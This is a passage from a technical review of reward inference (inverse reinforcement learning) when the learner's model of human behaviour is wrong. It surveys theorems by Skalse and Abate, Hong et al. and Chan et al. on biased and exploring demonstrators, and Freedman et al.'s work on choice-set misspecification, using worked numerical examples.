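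A learner that believes the ground is firm will watch either person walk right and conclude that they like moving straight to the right. If it moves a person with reward R₂ to firm ground and tells them to go right, they lose 1 at every step. The same advice is correct on the slippery ground where the learner observed them.

As with the discount rate, a smaller error requires more extreme rewards. If the person slips only 2% of the time, R₂ must give 99 instead of 2 for moving diagonally right. It is hard to imagine someone who dislikes moving right but does so for the 2% chance of slipping, but some real activities, such as playing the lottery, have this structure. A lottery player pays for every ticket in the hope of a rare prize, and an observer who believed that nobody ever wins might conclude that the player enjoys buying tickets.

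A learner can reduce one source of this error by counting how often each outcome occurs. After a few steps on the grid, the counts would include diagonal movements that its model treats as impossible. But people choose according to what they believe will happen, and their beliefs may be wrong. Counting outcomes doesn't reveal those beliefs, so even a learner with a perfect model of the environment can have the wrong transition function in its model of the person.

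Before these theorems, Viano and colleagues had studied wrong transition probabilities in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2021) and proposed an algorithm to reduce the damage. Skalse and Abate cite this work as an example of the kind of method their results make necessary.

### Why the optimistic bounds also hold

Hong and colleagues had proved that the error in the inferred parameters is at most proportional to the policy divergence, and that for wrong beliefs and wrong discount rates, this divergence approaches zero as the mistake does. Both these results and Theorems 3 to 5 are correct, although they appear to conflict, because they make different assumptions about the possible rewards and define success differently.

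In the example with values of +0.01 and −0.01, the inferred reward is nearly perfect by parameter distance but as wrong as possible by STARC distance. The person's true gap in value is 0.02, the learner infers −0.02, and the policy divergence is 0.0002. For gaps this close to zero, the log-probability curves downward at a rate of about 0.25, so the bound that Hong and colleagues proved on the squared error is (2/0.25) × 0.0002 = 0.0016. The actual squared error is 0.04², which is also 0.0016. The optimistic bound therefore almost exactly matches the error in the same example that demonstrates the pessimistic theorem.

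Neither measure is always better. If β is known, parameter distance correctly reflects how little is at stake here, although the loss adds up if the learner makes the same choice thousands of times. STARC distance is the same for a complete reversal whether the person cares very little or a great deal about the outcome.

In the discount-rate example, the size of the error depends mainly on which rewards the learner considers possible. Suppose the learner already knows that the walk from the café is worth 4 and the train 5, so it only has to infer the reward for the stop. If the real discount rate is 0.95 and the learner assumes 0.9, it infers 2.2 instead of 2. If it assumes 0.925, it infers 2.1. Halving the error in the discount rate therefore halves the error in the reward, as expected from the optimistic results. If the learner must also infer the reward for the walk, the error can be any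 size, because shaping can then move an unlimited amount of reward between the stop and the walk. Strong log-concavity rules out the case where both rewards are unknown.

The maximum size of a reward also matters, because both bounds that Hong and colleagues derived for particular biases are proportional to it. Skalse and Abate place no limit on reward size, so they can offset any reduction in the error by increasing the rewards.

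The divergence in Hong and colleagues' bound concerns one person with one true reward, averaged over the states that person visits. Skalse and Abate instead require the inference to succeed for every reward a person could have and every reward that would explain the person's behaviour, so a single failure, however rare, violates their definition.

The habit of taking the option on the left illustrates how rare such failures might be. Suppose people's true gaps in value follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With β = 1, a 2% habit reverses the inferred preference only for people who prefer the other option by less than about 0.04. These people make up 1.6% of the population, and each loses at most 0.04 in value by choosing the wrong option, but the worst-case STARC error is still 1.

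The optimistic bounds are the better guide for a learner that infers a few weights on a known scale from choices that clearly distinguish them. The pessimistic theorems are more relevant if the learner can assign any reward to any transition, particularly if someone will use the inferred reward in a different environment or with a different discount rate.

### Restricting the possible rewards

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition is a worst case, and their longer paper examines whether milder assumptions would change the results. One option is to assume that the learner favours some of the rewards that fit the data, such as small ones. This doesn't help much on its own. If two people behave identically but their rewards are at a distance of 1, the learner will infer the same reward for both, and that reward must be wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of them.

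Another option is to make assumptions only about the person. Excluding people who are nearly indifferent removes the counterexample behind Theorem 3. But Skalse and Abate show that for Theorems 4 and 5, every true reward has a distant reward that the learner can't distinguish from it, so excluding unusual people isn't enough. The distant reward may be very large, as in the discount-rate example.

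More becomes possible if the same restriction applies to both the person's real reward and the rewards the learner may infer. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, no two different rewards differ by S'-redistribution, so the proof of Theorem 5 no longer works. Likewise, if every reward is zero except on a single transition, no two different rewards differ by potential shaping, so the proof of Theorem 4 fails.

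These restrictions are demanding, since a commuter who cares about arriving on time has a reward that depends on the outcome as well as the action, and few people care about only one transition. Skalse and Abate warn that the assumed set of rewards must contain the true one, because otherwise the restriction is itself a misspecification.

In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate add that even with restricted rewards, "the overall picture is therefore still mostly unchanged". They argue that a Boltzmann learner with the wrong transition function infers exactly the right policy order only if the error has the same effect as a wrong β. This is correct, but it relies on the strict test from 2023, so it doesn't show that a small error in the transition function must still cause a large STARC error once the rewards are restricted. The commuter example with a cap of 10 suggests that restrictions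 can make a considerable difference for people with clear preferences.

The conference paper also outlines a probabilistic version. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set of likely rewards with probability at least 95%, and the learner always chooses from this set when one of its members fits. If the model is ε-robust on the set, the inferred reward is within ε of the true one with probability at least 95%. Skalse and Abate suggest the set might contain all rewards of low complexity.

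This version is closer to what a user of the method needs, because an occasional failure may be acceptable. It still requires good reason to believe that people's rewards are simple, and a proof that the model is robust on the chosen set. Simplicity alone doesn't guarantee robustness, since rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 are equally simple, and R₁ and R₂ on the slippery grid are roughly so.

### Discounting that changes with delay

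Theorems 4 and 5 assume that the person has a fixed discount rate, even if the learner doesn't know it. Skalse and Abate ended the conference paper by asking what happens with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), they address the related question of how much a learner with a correct behavioural model can infer about a person who discounts this way.

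Their example is a gym membership, with k = 1. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the task. Before buying the membership, the person values the full plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems better than going home. After buying it, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

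Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. Under any other kind, a person may rank the options differently later than at the start, so it is unclear which policy is "best". Skalse and Abate therefore define three new behavioural models that handle this conflict in different ways. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't infer enough about such a person's reward to identify the correct optimal policy. Neither more data nor a more accurate behavioural model would remove this limit, because the behaviour itself doesn't contain enough information about the reward.

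Suppose the person dislikes paying the membership fee and always buys the membership only because they intend to exercise, not foreseeing that they will change their mind and go home. Someone who discounts exponentially and chooses optimally would buy a membership they never use only if buying it had a reward of at least 0. A learner that wrongly assumes exponential discounting would therefore conclude that the person doesn't mind paying the fee.

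### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later papers accept that a wrong behavioural model is a problem and respond in different ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a simpler method for inferring rewards under the maximum causal entropy model and bounds the error from limited data. The method selects one of the many rewards that fit by imposing a normalisation, a convention that makes the answer unique but no more likely to be true. If the person doesn't follow the model, the method still yields a well-defined reward, but the paper acknowledges that this "need not equal the agent's structural reward".

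*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls inference from a fixed behavioural model potentially "highly brittle", citing Hong and colleagues and earlier work by Skalse and Abate. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and using these examples to learn directly how to infer reward from behaviour.

A third response is to observe the person in more than one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this can reduce the number of rewards that fit the person's behaviour. In the train example, rewards of 6 and 1 are indistinguishable from rewards of 26 and −79 as long as the train is on time 80% of the time. If that rises to 90%, the train is worth 5.5 under the first pair and 15.5 under the second. With β = 1, a commuter with the first pair would then take the train on about 48% of mornings, and a commuter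 with the second would take it on practically all of them.

The active learner that Villin and colleagues proposed in 2026 chooses its environments for this purpose. For misspecified experts, they assume that some reward close to the expert's true one explains the expert's behaviour. Theorem 1 permits the same kind of error, although they measure closeness between reward weights instead of by STARC distance. Under this assumption, they find that the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from the error due to limited data. This supports inference across several environments when the expert is nearly right in this sense. A person with a different discount rate may not satisfy the assumption, because the reward that explains their behaviour in one environment may not explain it in the next.

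## Tests with simulated biases and real players

The theorems don't show how much harm an ordinary human bias does in an ordinary task. Researchers have mostly studied this with simulated people because, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*, an experimenter can't choose a volunteer's biases and has no independent record of what the volunteer really wants. Asking the volunteer doesn't settle it, because the same biases may distort the answer. With a simulated person, the experimenter sets the true reward and can compare it directly with the inferred one.

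### Gridworlds with one unknown reward

Hong and colleagues tested their bound in three 8 × 4 gridworlds, which differ in the position of a waypoint. Each world also has a start, a goal, walls and lava. The demonstrator cannot leave the lava or the waypoint after entering it. Lava gives a reward of 0 for the rest of the run, and the waypoint gives a reward of 1. The goal has a reward of θ, whose true value is 3. On 30% of moves, the demonstrator goes in a different direction from the one they chose.

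The learner knows everything except θ, which it picks from 64 values between 1 and 4. It assumes a noisily optimal demonstrator who knows the true slip probability and discounts at 0.98. The actual demonstrators have one of two biases. Some underestimate the chance of slipping, so they head for the goal even when the waypoint is much closer and safer. Others discount too steeply and settle for the waypoint.

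A rough calculation shows how the second bias distorts θ. It ignores slips and noise, and assumes that the goal is six steps further away than the waypoint and that both give reward at every step once reached. The goal is then the better choice if 3γ⁶ is greater than 1, which means any discount rate γ above 0.83. A demonstrator with γ = 0.8 therefore stops at the waypoint. A learner that assumes γ = 0.98 can fit this choice only if θ × 0.98⁶ is less than 1, so it infers that θ is below 1.13.

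Hong and colleagues varied each bias from zero upwards. They calculated exactly how often each demonstrator visits each square, so there was no sampling error and they didn't need repeated runs. In all three worlds, the policy divergence and the squared error in θ rose together, and small divergences gave small errors. In one world the error rose especially fast as the belief about slipping got worse, but the divergence also rose especially fast. The divergence therefore predicted the error in the reward better than the size of the false belief did.

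This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it. Hong and colleagues don't report the curvature constant c for these worlds, so readers can't tell from the plots how close the errors come to the bound. They describe the error as growing less than proportionally with the divergence, which may be partly because the range of θ is limited. The true θ is 3 and the estimate can't exceed 4, so overestimating it can't give a squared error above 1. The design also rules out the failures that Skalse and Abate found, because only one reward is unknown.

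### Lunar Lander

The next tests used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter is the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 32 candidate values. The learner's model of the pilot is a near-optimal policy that Hong and colleagues trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used three pad positions and, for each setting, drew 10 data sets of 10,000 observations.

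The first group of simulated pilots overestimated the sideways acceleration from the thrusters, so they used too little power and came down short of the pad. (An appendix describes them as underestimating it, but that would make them overshoot.) Hong and colleagues produced the second group by stopping training early, at various fractions of the full number of iterations. The results for both groups resembled those from the gridworlds, with a small error in the pad's inferred position wherever the divergence was small.

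### Ten human players

For the test with people, Hong and colleagues simplified the controls and recorded 10 human players. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off to one side. The demonstrator was a single policy trained to imitate all ten. The learner's model of the demonstrator acted like the players with probability α and like the near-optimal pilot otherwise. As α rose, both the policy divergence and the error in the pad's position fell.

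Much of this result follows from the design. If p is the demonstrator's policy and q the near-optimal one, then for any mixture

KL divergence of p from αp + (1 − α)q ≤ (1 − α) × KL divergence of p from q.

The divergence therefore had to shrink. At α = 1 the learner's model matches the demonstrator's policy, so with enough data the inference should also be correct.

The error can also fall steadily for simple reasons as the learner's model approaches the players' policy. Suppose a skilled pilot fires the sideways thruster on 20% of steps if the pad is at position 0 and on 60% if it is at position 1, with a proportional share in between. The players fire it half as often, so with the pad at 1, they fire on 30% of steps. A learner that expects skilled pilots puts the pad at 0.25. If it instead assumes an equal mixture of the skilled pilot's policy and the players' policy, it puts the pad at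 0.5, and if it uses the players' policy alone, it puts the pad at 1.

The error could have stayed large until α was almost 1. It didn't, which is mild evidence against the kind of brittleness in the worst-case theorem. But researchers improving a behavioural model can't mix in the real policy, as this test did. If they add loss aversion and leave out three other biases, the model may not move straight towards the real policy.

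An appendix reports the reverse test, in which the learner always assumes a near-optimal pilot and the demonstrator gradually becomes more like the players. The reward error again grew with the divergence. The final setting, which pairs a fully human policy with a learner that expects an expert, is the closest these experiments come to practice.

### Eight biases in one equation

Chan and colleagues covered many more biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

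V(s) = highest value, over all actions a, of Σ P(s′ given s, a) × ( r + γ V(s′) ).

A rational planner applies this equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each bias alters one part of it.

| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | An average over actions, weighted by exp(β × value), replaces the highest value |
| Illusion of control | Each probability P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
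| Optimism or pessimism | Each P is multiplied by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescaled; ω is positive for optimists |
| Prospect bias | A gain of x counts as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x as −c ln(1 + x) |
| Extremal bias | The larger of r and (1 − w)r + wV replaces r + γV, so peaks matter more than totals |
| Short-sighted discounting | γ is too low |
| Short horizon | The planner applies the equation only h times, so rewards more than h steps away count for nothing |
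| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) replaces r + γV |

Under the last formula, a reward of R that is t steps away is worth R/(1 + ktR). The discounting is hyperbolic in the delay, but it is steeper for large rewards than for small ones.

The main experiment uses 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each carry a reward with four possible values, which gives 64 possible reward functions. The learner watches 3, 15 or 30 steps and applies Bayes' rule exactly. Chan and colleagues score it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. A perfect inference scores 0, and a learner that keeps its prior scores ln 64, or 4.16.

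### When a known bias helps

In the first round of tests, the learner knew which bias the person had and how strong it was. Many settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. But every bias except the prospect bias had at least one setting that, with enough data, gave better inferences than perfect rationality. With 30 steps, the best was optimism at ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and Boltzmann rationality at β = 10. (The name of the second is misleading at that setting, because a person with n = 0.1 believes they have almost no control.)

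A statistical test found the differences significant, but it compared the best setting of each bias on more than 800,000 simulated results, where even a trivial difference would be significant. The explanation for the differences is more persuasive. Rational people with different rewards often do exactly the same thing, and a bias can make them behave differently from each other.

Chan and colleagues show that a biased person's behavior can reveal more about their rewards than a rational person's. Their example is a 5 × 5 gridworld with ice, holes and two reward cells. Suppose one cell is worth 4 and the other either 1 or 0. A rational person always takes a detour around a hole to reach the 4, so their route reveals nothing about the other cell. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the other cell if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. A learner that models this short horizon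 can therefore infer the cell's value from the person's route.

They also prove that a Boltzmann-rational person's choices can fully determine the reward in cases where a perfectly rational person's choices give no information about it. If one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0, a perfectly rational person always takes the first. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes takes the second, and the learner can work out θ from how often this happens. The proof assumes the learner knows that frequency exactly. With β = 1, distinguishing θ = 9 from θ = 10 requires distinguishing a rate of one mistake in 8,100 choices from one in 22,000, so in practice the advantage is limited to fairly small values of θ.

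The same effect appeared in a driving simulation. A driver tries to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the learner must infer which of four possible weights the driver puts on speed. Each driver plans 3, 5 or 7 time steps ahead, and the learner is given this number.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Return from optimising the inferred weights |
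|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The log losses come from Bayesian inference over the four weights. With the longest horizon, all four drivers merge in much the same way, and the log loss is almost exactly that of a random guess among the four (ln 4, or 1.386). With shorter horizons, drivers who care enough about speed leave the road to overtake the car in front. If two of the four do so, observing a driver still leaves two possible weights, and the log loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If only one does, the average log loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.824. The figures for horizons 3 and 5 fit these two cases closely.

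The last two columns come from a different method, which estimates the weights directly. A similarity of 1 means that the inferred weights are in the right proportions, and a return of 1 matches the best possible drive. Chan and colleagues started this method's search from the true weights, which makes its results look better than they should at every horizon.

### When the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality

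The second round of tests is closer to practice because the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, while the people had the same biases as before. This mistake hurt reward inference far more than switching from one correctly modelled bias to another, and in some cases the learner would have done better to keep its prior.

Another gridworld example shows how this happens. A person has one reward cell above them and another below, and walks down. They plan at most four steps ahead, so the upper cell is beyond their planning horizon. For illustration, the upper cell is worth 4 and is seven steps away, while the lower is worth 1 and is three steps away. The learner allows each cell a value of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes 25 combinations. The example ignores slips and treats the walk as one choice between up and down, with γ = 0.99.

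1. The person sees one reward, worth 1, and goes to it. They would do the same whatever the upper cell was worth.
2. The learner assumes the person has considered both cells. Under the true rewards, going up would be worth 0.99⁶ × 4 = 3.77 and going down 0.99² × 1 = 0.98.
3. With β = 10, this gap of 2.79 makes going down less likely than one in a trillion, so the learner all but rules out the true rewards.
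4. What remains are the combinations in which the lower cell is worth at least as much as the upper one. The learner is now almost certain of something false.

The log loss is about 30, compared with ln 25, or 3.2, for the prior. A learner that accounted for the short horizon would infer only that the lower cell is worth something. That inference is correct, but it reduces the log loss only slightly from the prior's, to about 3.0.

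The high β causes some of the error in this example. With β = 1, the same walk gives a log loss of about 5.4, which is still worse than the prior's, but by much less. Chan and colleagues compared the biased models with a Boltzmann model at a fixed β, and a lower value might have narrowed the gap. A lower β wouldn't have removed the error in the example, because the learner would still explain a failure to look ahead as a preference for the lower cell.

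The learner didn't need a perfect model of the bias. It often did much better than the Boltzmann model when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, mistaking a short horizon for a low discount rate or the reverse.

### Comparing the two studies

The two papers' findings are compatible, although Hong and colleagues call theirs reassuring and Chan and colleagues call theirs daunting. Both found that a more accurate behavioural model gives a more accurate reward. They differ mainly in how wrong the learner's model was. The plots that reassured Hong and colleagues show what happens as a bias shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues compared the right model with one that leaves out the bias entirely. Those two models can diverge widely, and the bound allows a large error when they do.

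The measures differ too. The squared error in Hong's gridworlds can never exceed 4, however confident the learner is, whereas log loss has no upper limit and penalises confident mistakes severely. Hong's learner also had to find only one number, with plentiful data, while Chan's had to find three rewards from at most 30 steps.

Hong's experiments support only the claim that common biases don't produce sudden large errors when the learner has one well-defined quantity to infer. Chan's experiments give good evidence that ignoring a strong bias can be worse than inferring nothing, at least in small simulated worlds. Neither study tested the inferred reward in a new environment, where the theorems of Skalse and Abate predict the worst failures.

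### Drivers who overlook the ice

In both studies the simulated people see everything around them, even if they plan badly. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who notice only some of the objects on the road. Before setting off, the driver picks which objects to pay attention to, then plans perfectly as if nothing else existed. In the test, the driver tends to overlook patches of ice, where the car slips sideways 40% of the time.

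Banerjee and colleagues fitted standard inverse reinforcement learning to 100 such trips. They gave the learner the rewards for reaching the goal and the penalties for collisions, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust β, the discount rate and a rate of purely random actions. Even so, the best fit was poor. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted policy crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted policy was also noisier and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

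So a wrong model may fail even to reproduce the behaviour. Checking the learner's predictions can then reveal the problem, but this check doesn't help with the more flexible learners described earlier, because they fit the behaviour perfectly.

A later experiment in the same paper used ten real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, but the driver under study was again a trained policy with artificial biases. Banerjee and colleagues call testing on human behaviour an important next step.

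### Demonstrators who are still learning

Hong's half-trained pilots fly badly but don't improve while the learner observes them, whereas a person new to a task improves with practice and may also be finding out what they like. For example, someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers doesn't start with a fixed preference hidden by noise.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes a simple version of this problem. A person repeatedly chooses among slot machines without knowing how much each one pays, and sees the payout after each choice. An observer has to infer the payouts from the person's choices alone.

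Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can and can't infer under two assumptions about the person. The weaker assumption is that the person has "no regret", meaning that the average reward they lose per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. The observer can learn which action is best for such a person by always predicting that it is the person's latest action. For rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the person's.

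The learner isn't guaranteed to infer anything else. If the person takes the same action every time, the other actions may all be just as good or all be worthless. The person has no regret in either case, and the learner can't distinguish the two cases with any amount of data.

The stronger assumption is that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that get closer to the truth over time. Such a person keeps taking the worse actions occasionally, so the observer can count how often they take each action and convert the frequencies into rewards, as in the ordinary Boltzmann model. If β is known, the average error shrinks to zero, because the early choices, based on poor estimates, make up a shrinking share of the record.

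The guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of data. For three actions worth 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1 and a person whose estimation errors add up to √t after t steps, the guarantee limits the error after 10,000 choices only to about 1.3, which hardly helps when the rewards span a range of 2. The actual sampling error would usually be a few hundredths. The paper contains no experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that the assumption models human limitations poorly, since a person has to know the rewards perfectly to make exactly the mistakes that the Boltzmann formula predicts.

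The counterexample is consistent with *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), which showed that an observer can recover the rewards by watching certain people who have low regret. Those people follow a known strategy that makes them try every option now and then, whereas the person in the counterexample never explores.

Guo and colleagues also proved a limit on what exploration reveals. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) states it as an average error of at least 1/(16√N) for an option that the person tries N times. A person who learns efficiently soon gives up on poor options, trying them only about ln T times in T rounds, so their choices reveal less about those options than a slower learner's would. For such a person, going from a million rounds to a trillion lowers the minimum error for a poor option only from about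 0.017 to 0.012.

Petriconi and colleagues therefore try to infer the person's current beliefs about the rewards, not the true rewards. They assume that the person's chance of playing a machine depends on how good it seems and how uncertain the person is about it. If the observer knows the person's initial uncertainty and how much the payouts vary, it can calculate their current uncertainty from how often they have played each machine. It then needs only the choice probabilities to calculate the believed gap.

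Suppose someone plays machine A 80% of the time and machine B 20%, and their uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. In one version of the model, which uses the normal distribution, they believe A is better by 0.84 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.59. If they still play 80 to 20 after enough rounds to halve both uncertainties, they must believe the gap is half as large. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer a gap of ln 4, or 1.39, both times, because it treats exploration as noise.

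The method works only while the person is still undecided, because near-certain choices make the inferred gap unreliable here too. Petriconi and colleagues therefore leave out the rounds in which the person plays A almost every time. Their experiments use simulated players. Even a perfect reconstruction of the player's beliefs includes the player's mistakes. If B is the better machine but paid badly the first few times, the observer will correctly report that the player thinks A is better.

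## Mistaking which options the person had

Most of the learners described so far have the right set of options but the wrong model of how the person chose among them. The Boltzmann formula depends on both, because it divides exp(β × value) for the chosen option by the sum of the same term over all the options. Adding an option to the sum lowers the probability of the person's choice, and lowers it most under rewards that favour the added option. The learner therefore treats each unchosen option in the sum as one the person could have had and turned down.

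How easily the learner gets this set wrong depends on the kind of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the formula to many kinds of feedback. When a learner asks someone which of two recordings is better, both options are known. When someone demonstrates a task, the learner has to guess what else they could have demonstrated, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead to a worse inference. Steinhardt and Evans had already pointed out, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), that if a learner wrongly assumes someone can take a certain action, it may conclude that they place a high value on not taking it.

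Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts. A customer notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A learner that assumes the customer compared both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

### A reversed update

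A version with three packs shows how assuming the wrong set of options can reverse a conclusion. A shopper sees a 100-gram pack of peanuts and a 200-gram pack at the same price and takes the larger one. A 400-gram pack, also at that price, is on the bottom shelf, where the shopper doesn't look. The learner considers it equally likely that the shopper wants more peanuts, with each 100 grams worth +1, or fewer, with each 100 grams worth −1. The shopper actually wants more, and β = 1.

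A learner that knows which packs the shopper saw calculates

P(200 g | wants more) = e² / (e¹ + e²) = 0.73,

P(200 g | wants fewer) = e⁻² / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.27.

Its belief that the shopper wants more peanuts rises from 50% to 73%. Now suppose the learner doesn't know about the 100-gram pack and thinks the shopper compared the 200-gram pack with the 400-gram one. It calculates

P(200 g | wants more) = e² / (e² + e⁴) = 0.12,

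P(200 g | wants fewer) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.88.

Its belief drops to 12%. This learner mistakenly leaves out a pack that the shopper rejected and includes one that they never saw. The table shows the effect of each mistake.

| Packs the learner thinks the shopper saw | Belief that the shopper wants more |
|---|---|
| 100 g and 200 g (correct) | 73% |
| 200 g only | 50% |
| 100 g, 200 g and 400 g | 31% |
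| 200 g and 400 g | 12% |

Leaving the rejected pack out of the assumed options makes the purchase uninformative. Including the unseen pack is enough on its own to make the purchase evidence for the wrong hypothesis, and making both mistakes is even worse.

### Five classes of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the assumed set of options overlaps with the real one, and by whether the person could choose the option with the highest true reward across both sets. They exclude cases in which the person picks an option outside the assumed set, because the learner could then detect the error and fall back on a safe policy.

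| Class | Assumed set | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller than the real set | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger than the real set | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlaps with the real set | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger than the real set | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly overlaps with the real set | No | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a smaller assumed set can't contain an option that the person lacked.

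In class A1, the learner loses information because it leaves out some of the options the person rejected. In class A2, it assumes the person rejected options they never had. Those options were worse than the one they chose, so the imaginary rejections usually support the right conclusion. Class A3 combines the two errors.

The B classes mislead the learner because it assumes that the person turned down a better option. In class B3, the assumed options may also leave out everything worse than the person's choice. The choice is then the worst of the assumed options under the true reward, so the learner moves towards the opposite reward. This happens when the learner assumes that the shopper saw only the 200-gram and 400-gram packs.

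If the person had only one option, their choice can look like the worst even outside class B3, the only class where Freedman and colleagues say this can happen. The customer in their own example noticed only one pack, which makes it a B2 case, and that pack was the worse of the two in the learner's set. The learner can also update in the wrong direction when the choice doesn't look like the worst. With all three packs in the assumed set, the 200-gram pack is in the middle, and the probability the learner gives the truth still falls to 31%.

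### Experiments in gridworlds

The regret figures in the table come from four gridworlds of 20 × 20 squares. A simulated person starts in the upper left corner and can move in eight directions. The run ends when they reach the goal in the lower right corner, or after 35 steps. The reward depends on the lava they cross, the number of steps they take and whether they reach the goal. The learner is given the weight on the goal and infers the other two weights.

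For each gridworld, Freedman and colleagues collected every route that is optimal under at least one of the possible rewards. From these routes they drew six random pairs of real and assumed sets for each class, for a total of 24 pairs per class across the gridworlds. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in the real set. The learner then updated its beliefs separately with the real set and the assumed set, and planned a route from each result. Regret is the true reward lost by using the assumed set instead of the real one. It is negative when the assumed set happens to lead to a better route.

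The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to how good the learner's route was. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very large losses. The worst was 24.7, which accounts for half of the mean, while the largest losses in A3 and B2 were 1.2 and 1.6. With 24 cases and a standard deviation of 6.4, the standard error of the B3 mean is about 1.3. The experiment is good evidence that B3 errors can cause large losses, but it gives only a rough estimate of the average loss.

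In one of the B3 cases, the person had only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The learner's set contained shorter routes with less lava than the chosen one, and no worse routes, so it inferred that the person wanted to cross lava and to take as long as possible, although the person disliked both. When Freedman and colleagues gave the learner a B2 set that included the rejected route, it correctly inferred from the same demonstration that the person disliked lava, but it still got the weight on route length wrong.

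Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets are a poor model of what people overlook, so they also tried a more realistic bias in a fifth gridworld. The simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, as someone might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The learner also considers a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The best route the person considers is long and crosses lava, and overlooking that one other route is enough to give the learner a regret of 0.67.

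### When the errors cancel

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret from using the wrong set is zero under certain conditions. The person must make the same choice from either set, and it must be equally likely that either set is the real one and the other is the assumed one. Suppose a shopper who wants more peanuts sees the 200-gram and 400-gram packs and buys the larger. The learner's belief in the truth rises to 88% if it assumes the correct set, and to 96% if it wrongly adds the 100-gram pack. If instead the shopper sees all three packs and the learner assumes only the larger two, its belief rises to 88% instead of 96%. The gain in the first case equals the loss in the second, so they cancel on average.

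This result offers little reassurance in practice. The two directions of error aren't equally likely, because a learner that lists everything physically possible will nearly always assume too many options. The theorem also excludes the harmful cases, since a shopper who overlooked the 400-gram pack would probably have chosen differently if they had seen it.

### Whether to assume too many options or too few

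Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise assuming a large set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. In the peanut example, adding the 100-gram pack to the worst set improves the learner's belief from 12% to 31%. But the improvement disappears with more purchases. Suppose the shopper comes back ten times and buys the 200-gram pack on seven visits and the 100-gram pack on three, which is close to the expected split. The learner with the correct set puts the odds at 55 to 1 that the shopper wants more peanuts. The learner that also includes the 400-gram pack puts them at about 1.5 million to 1 that the shopper wants fewer, because someone who wanted more would hardly ever have passed up the largest pack.

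The smaller wrong set, with only the 200-gram and 400-gram packs, is worse after one purchase but easier to detect. The shopper has a 96% chance of buying the 100-gram pack, which this set excludes, at least once in ten visits, whereas no purchase would contradict the larger set.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the opposite advice. In its example, a person uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but can't spill less than 75% of the coffee. If the robot assumes they could have spilled any amount, including none, it concludes that they wanted to spill it. If it instead compares the demonstration only with clumsier ones that spill more, it infers that they were trying to keep the cup upright.

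Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a person who always picks the best option they have, assuming too few options has a better worst case than assuming too many. An option that is best in the real set is also best in any subset that contains it, so the true reward always remains possible. At worst, the assumed set contains only the person's choice, and the learner learns nothing. If the assumed set is too large, an added option may be better than the person's choice under the true reward. The learner then rules out the true reward and may become certain of a false one.

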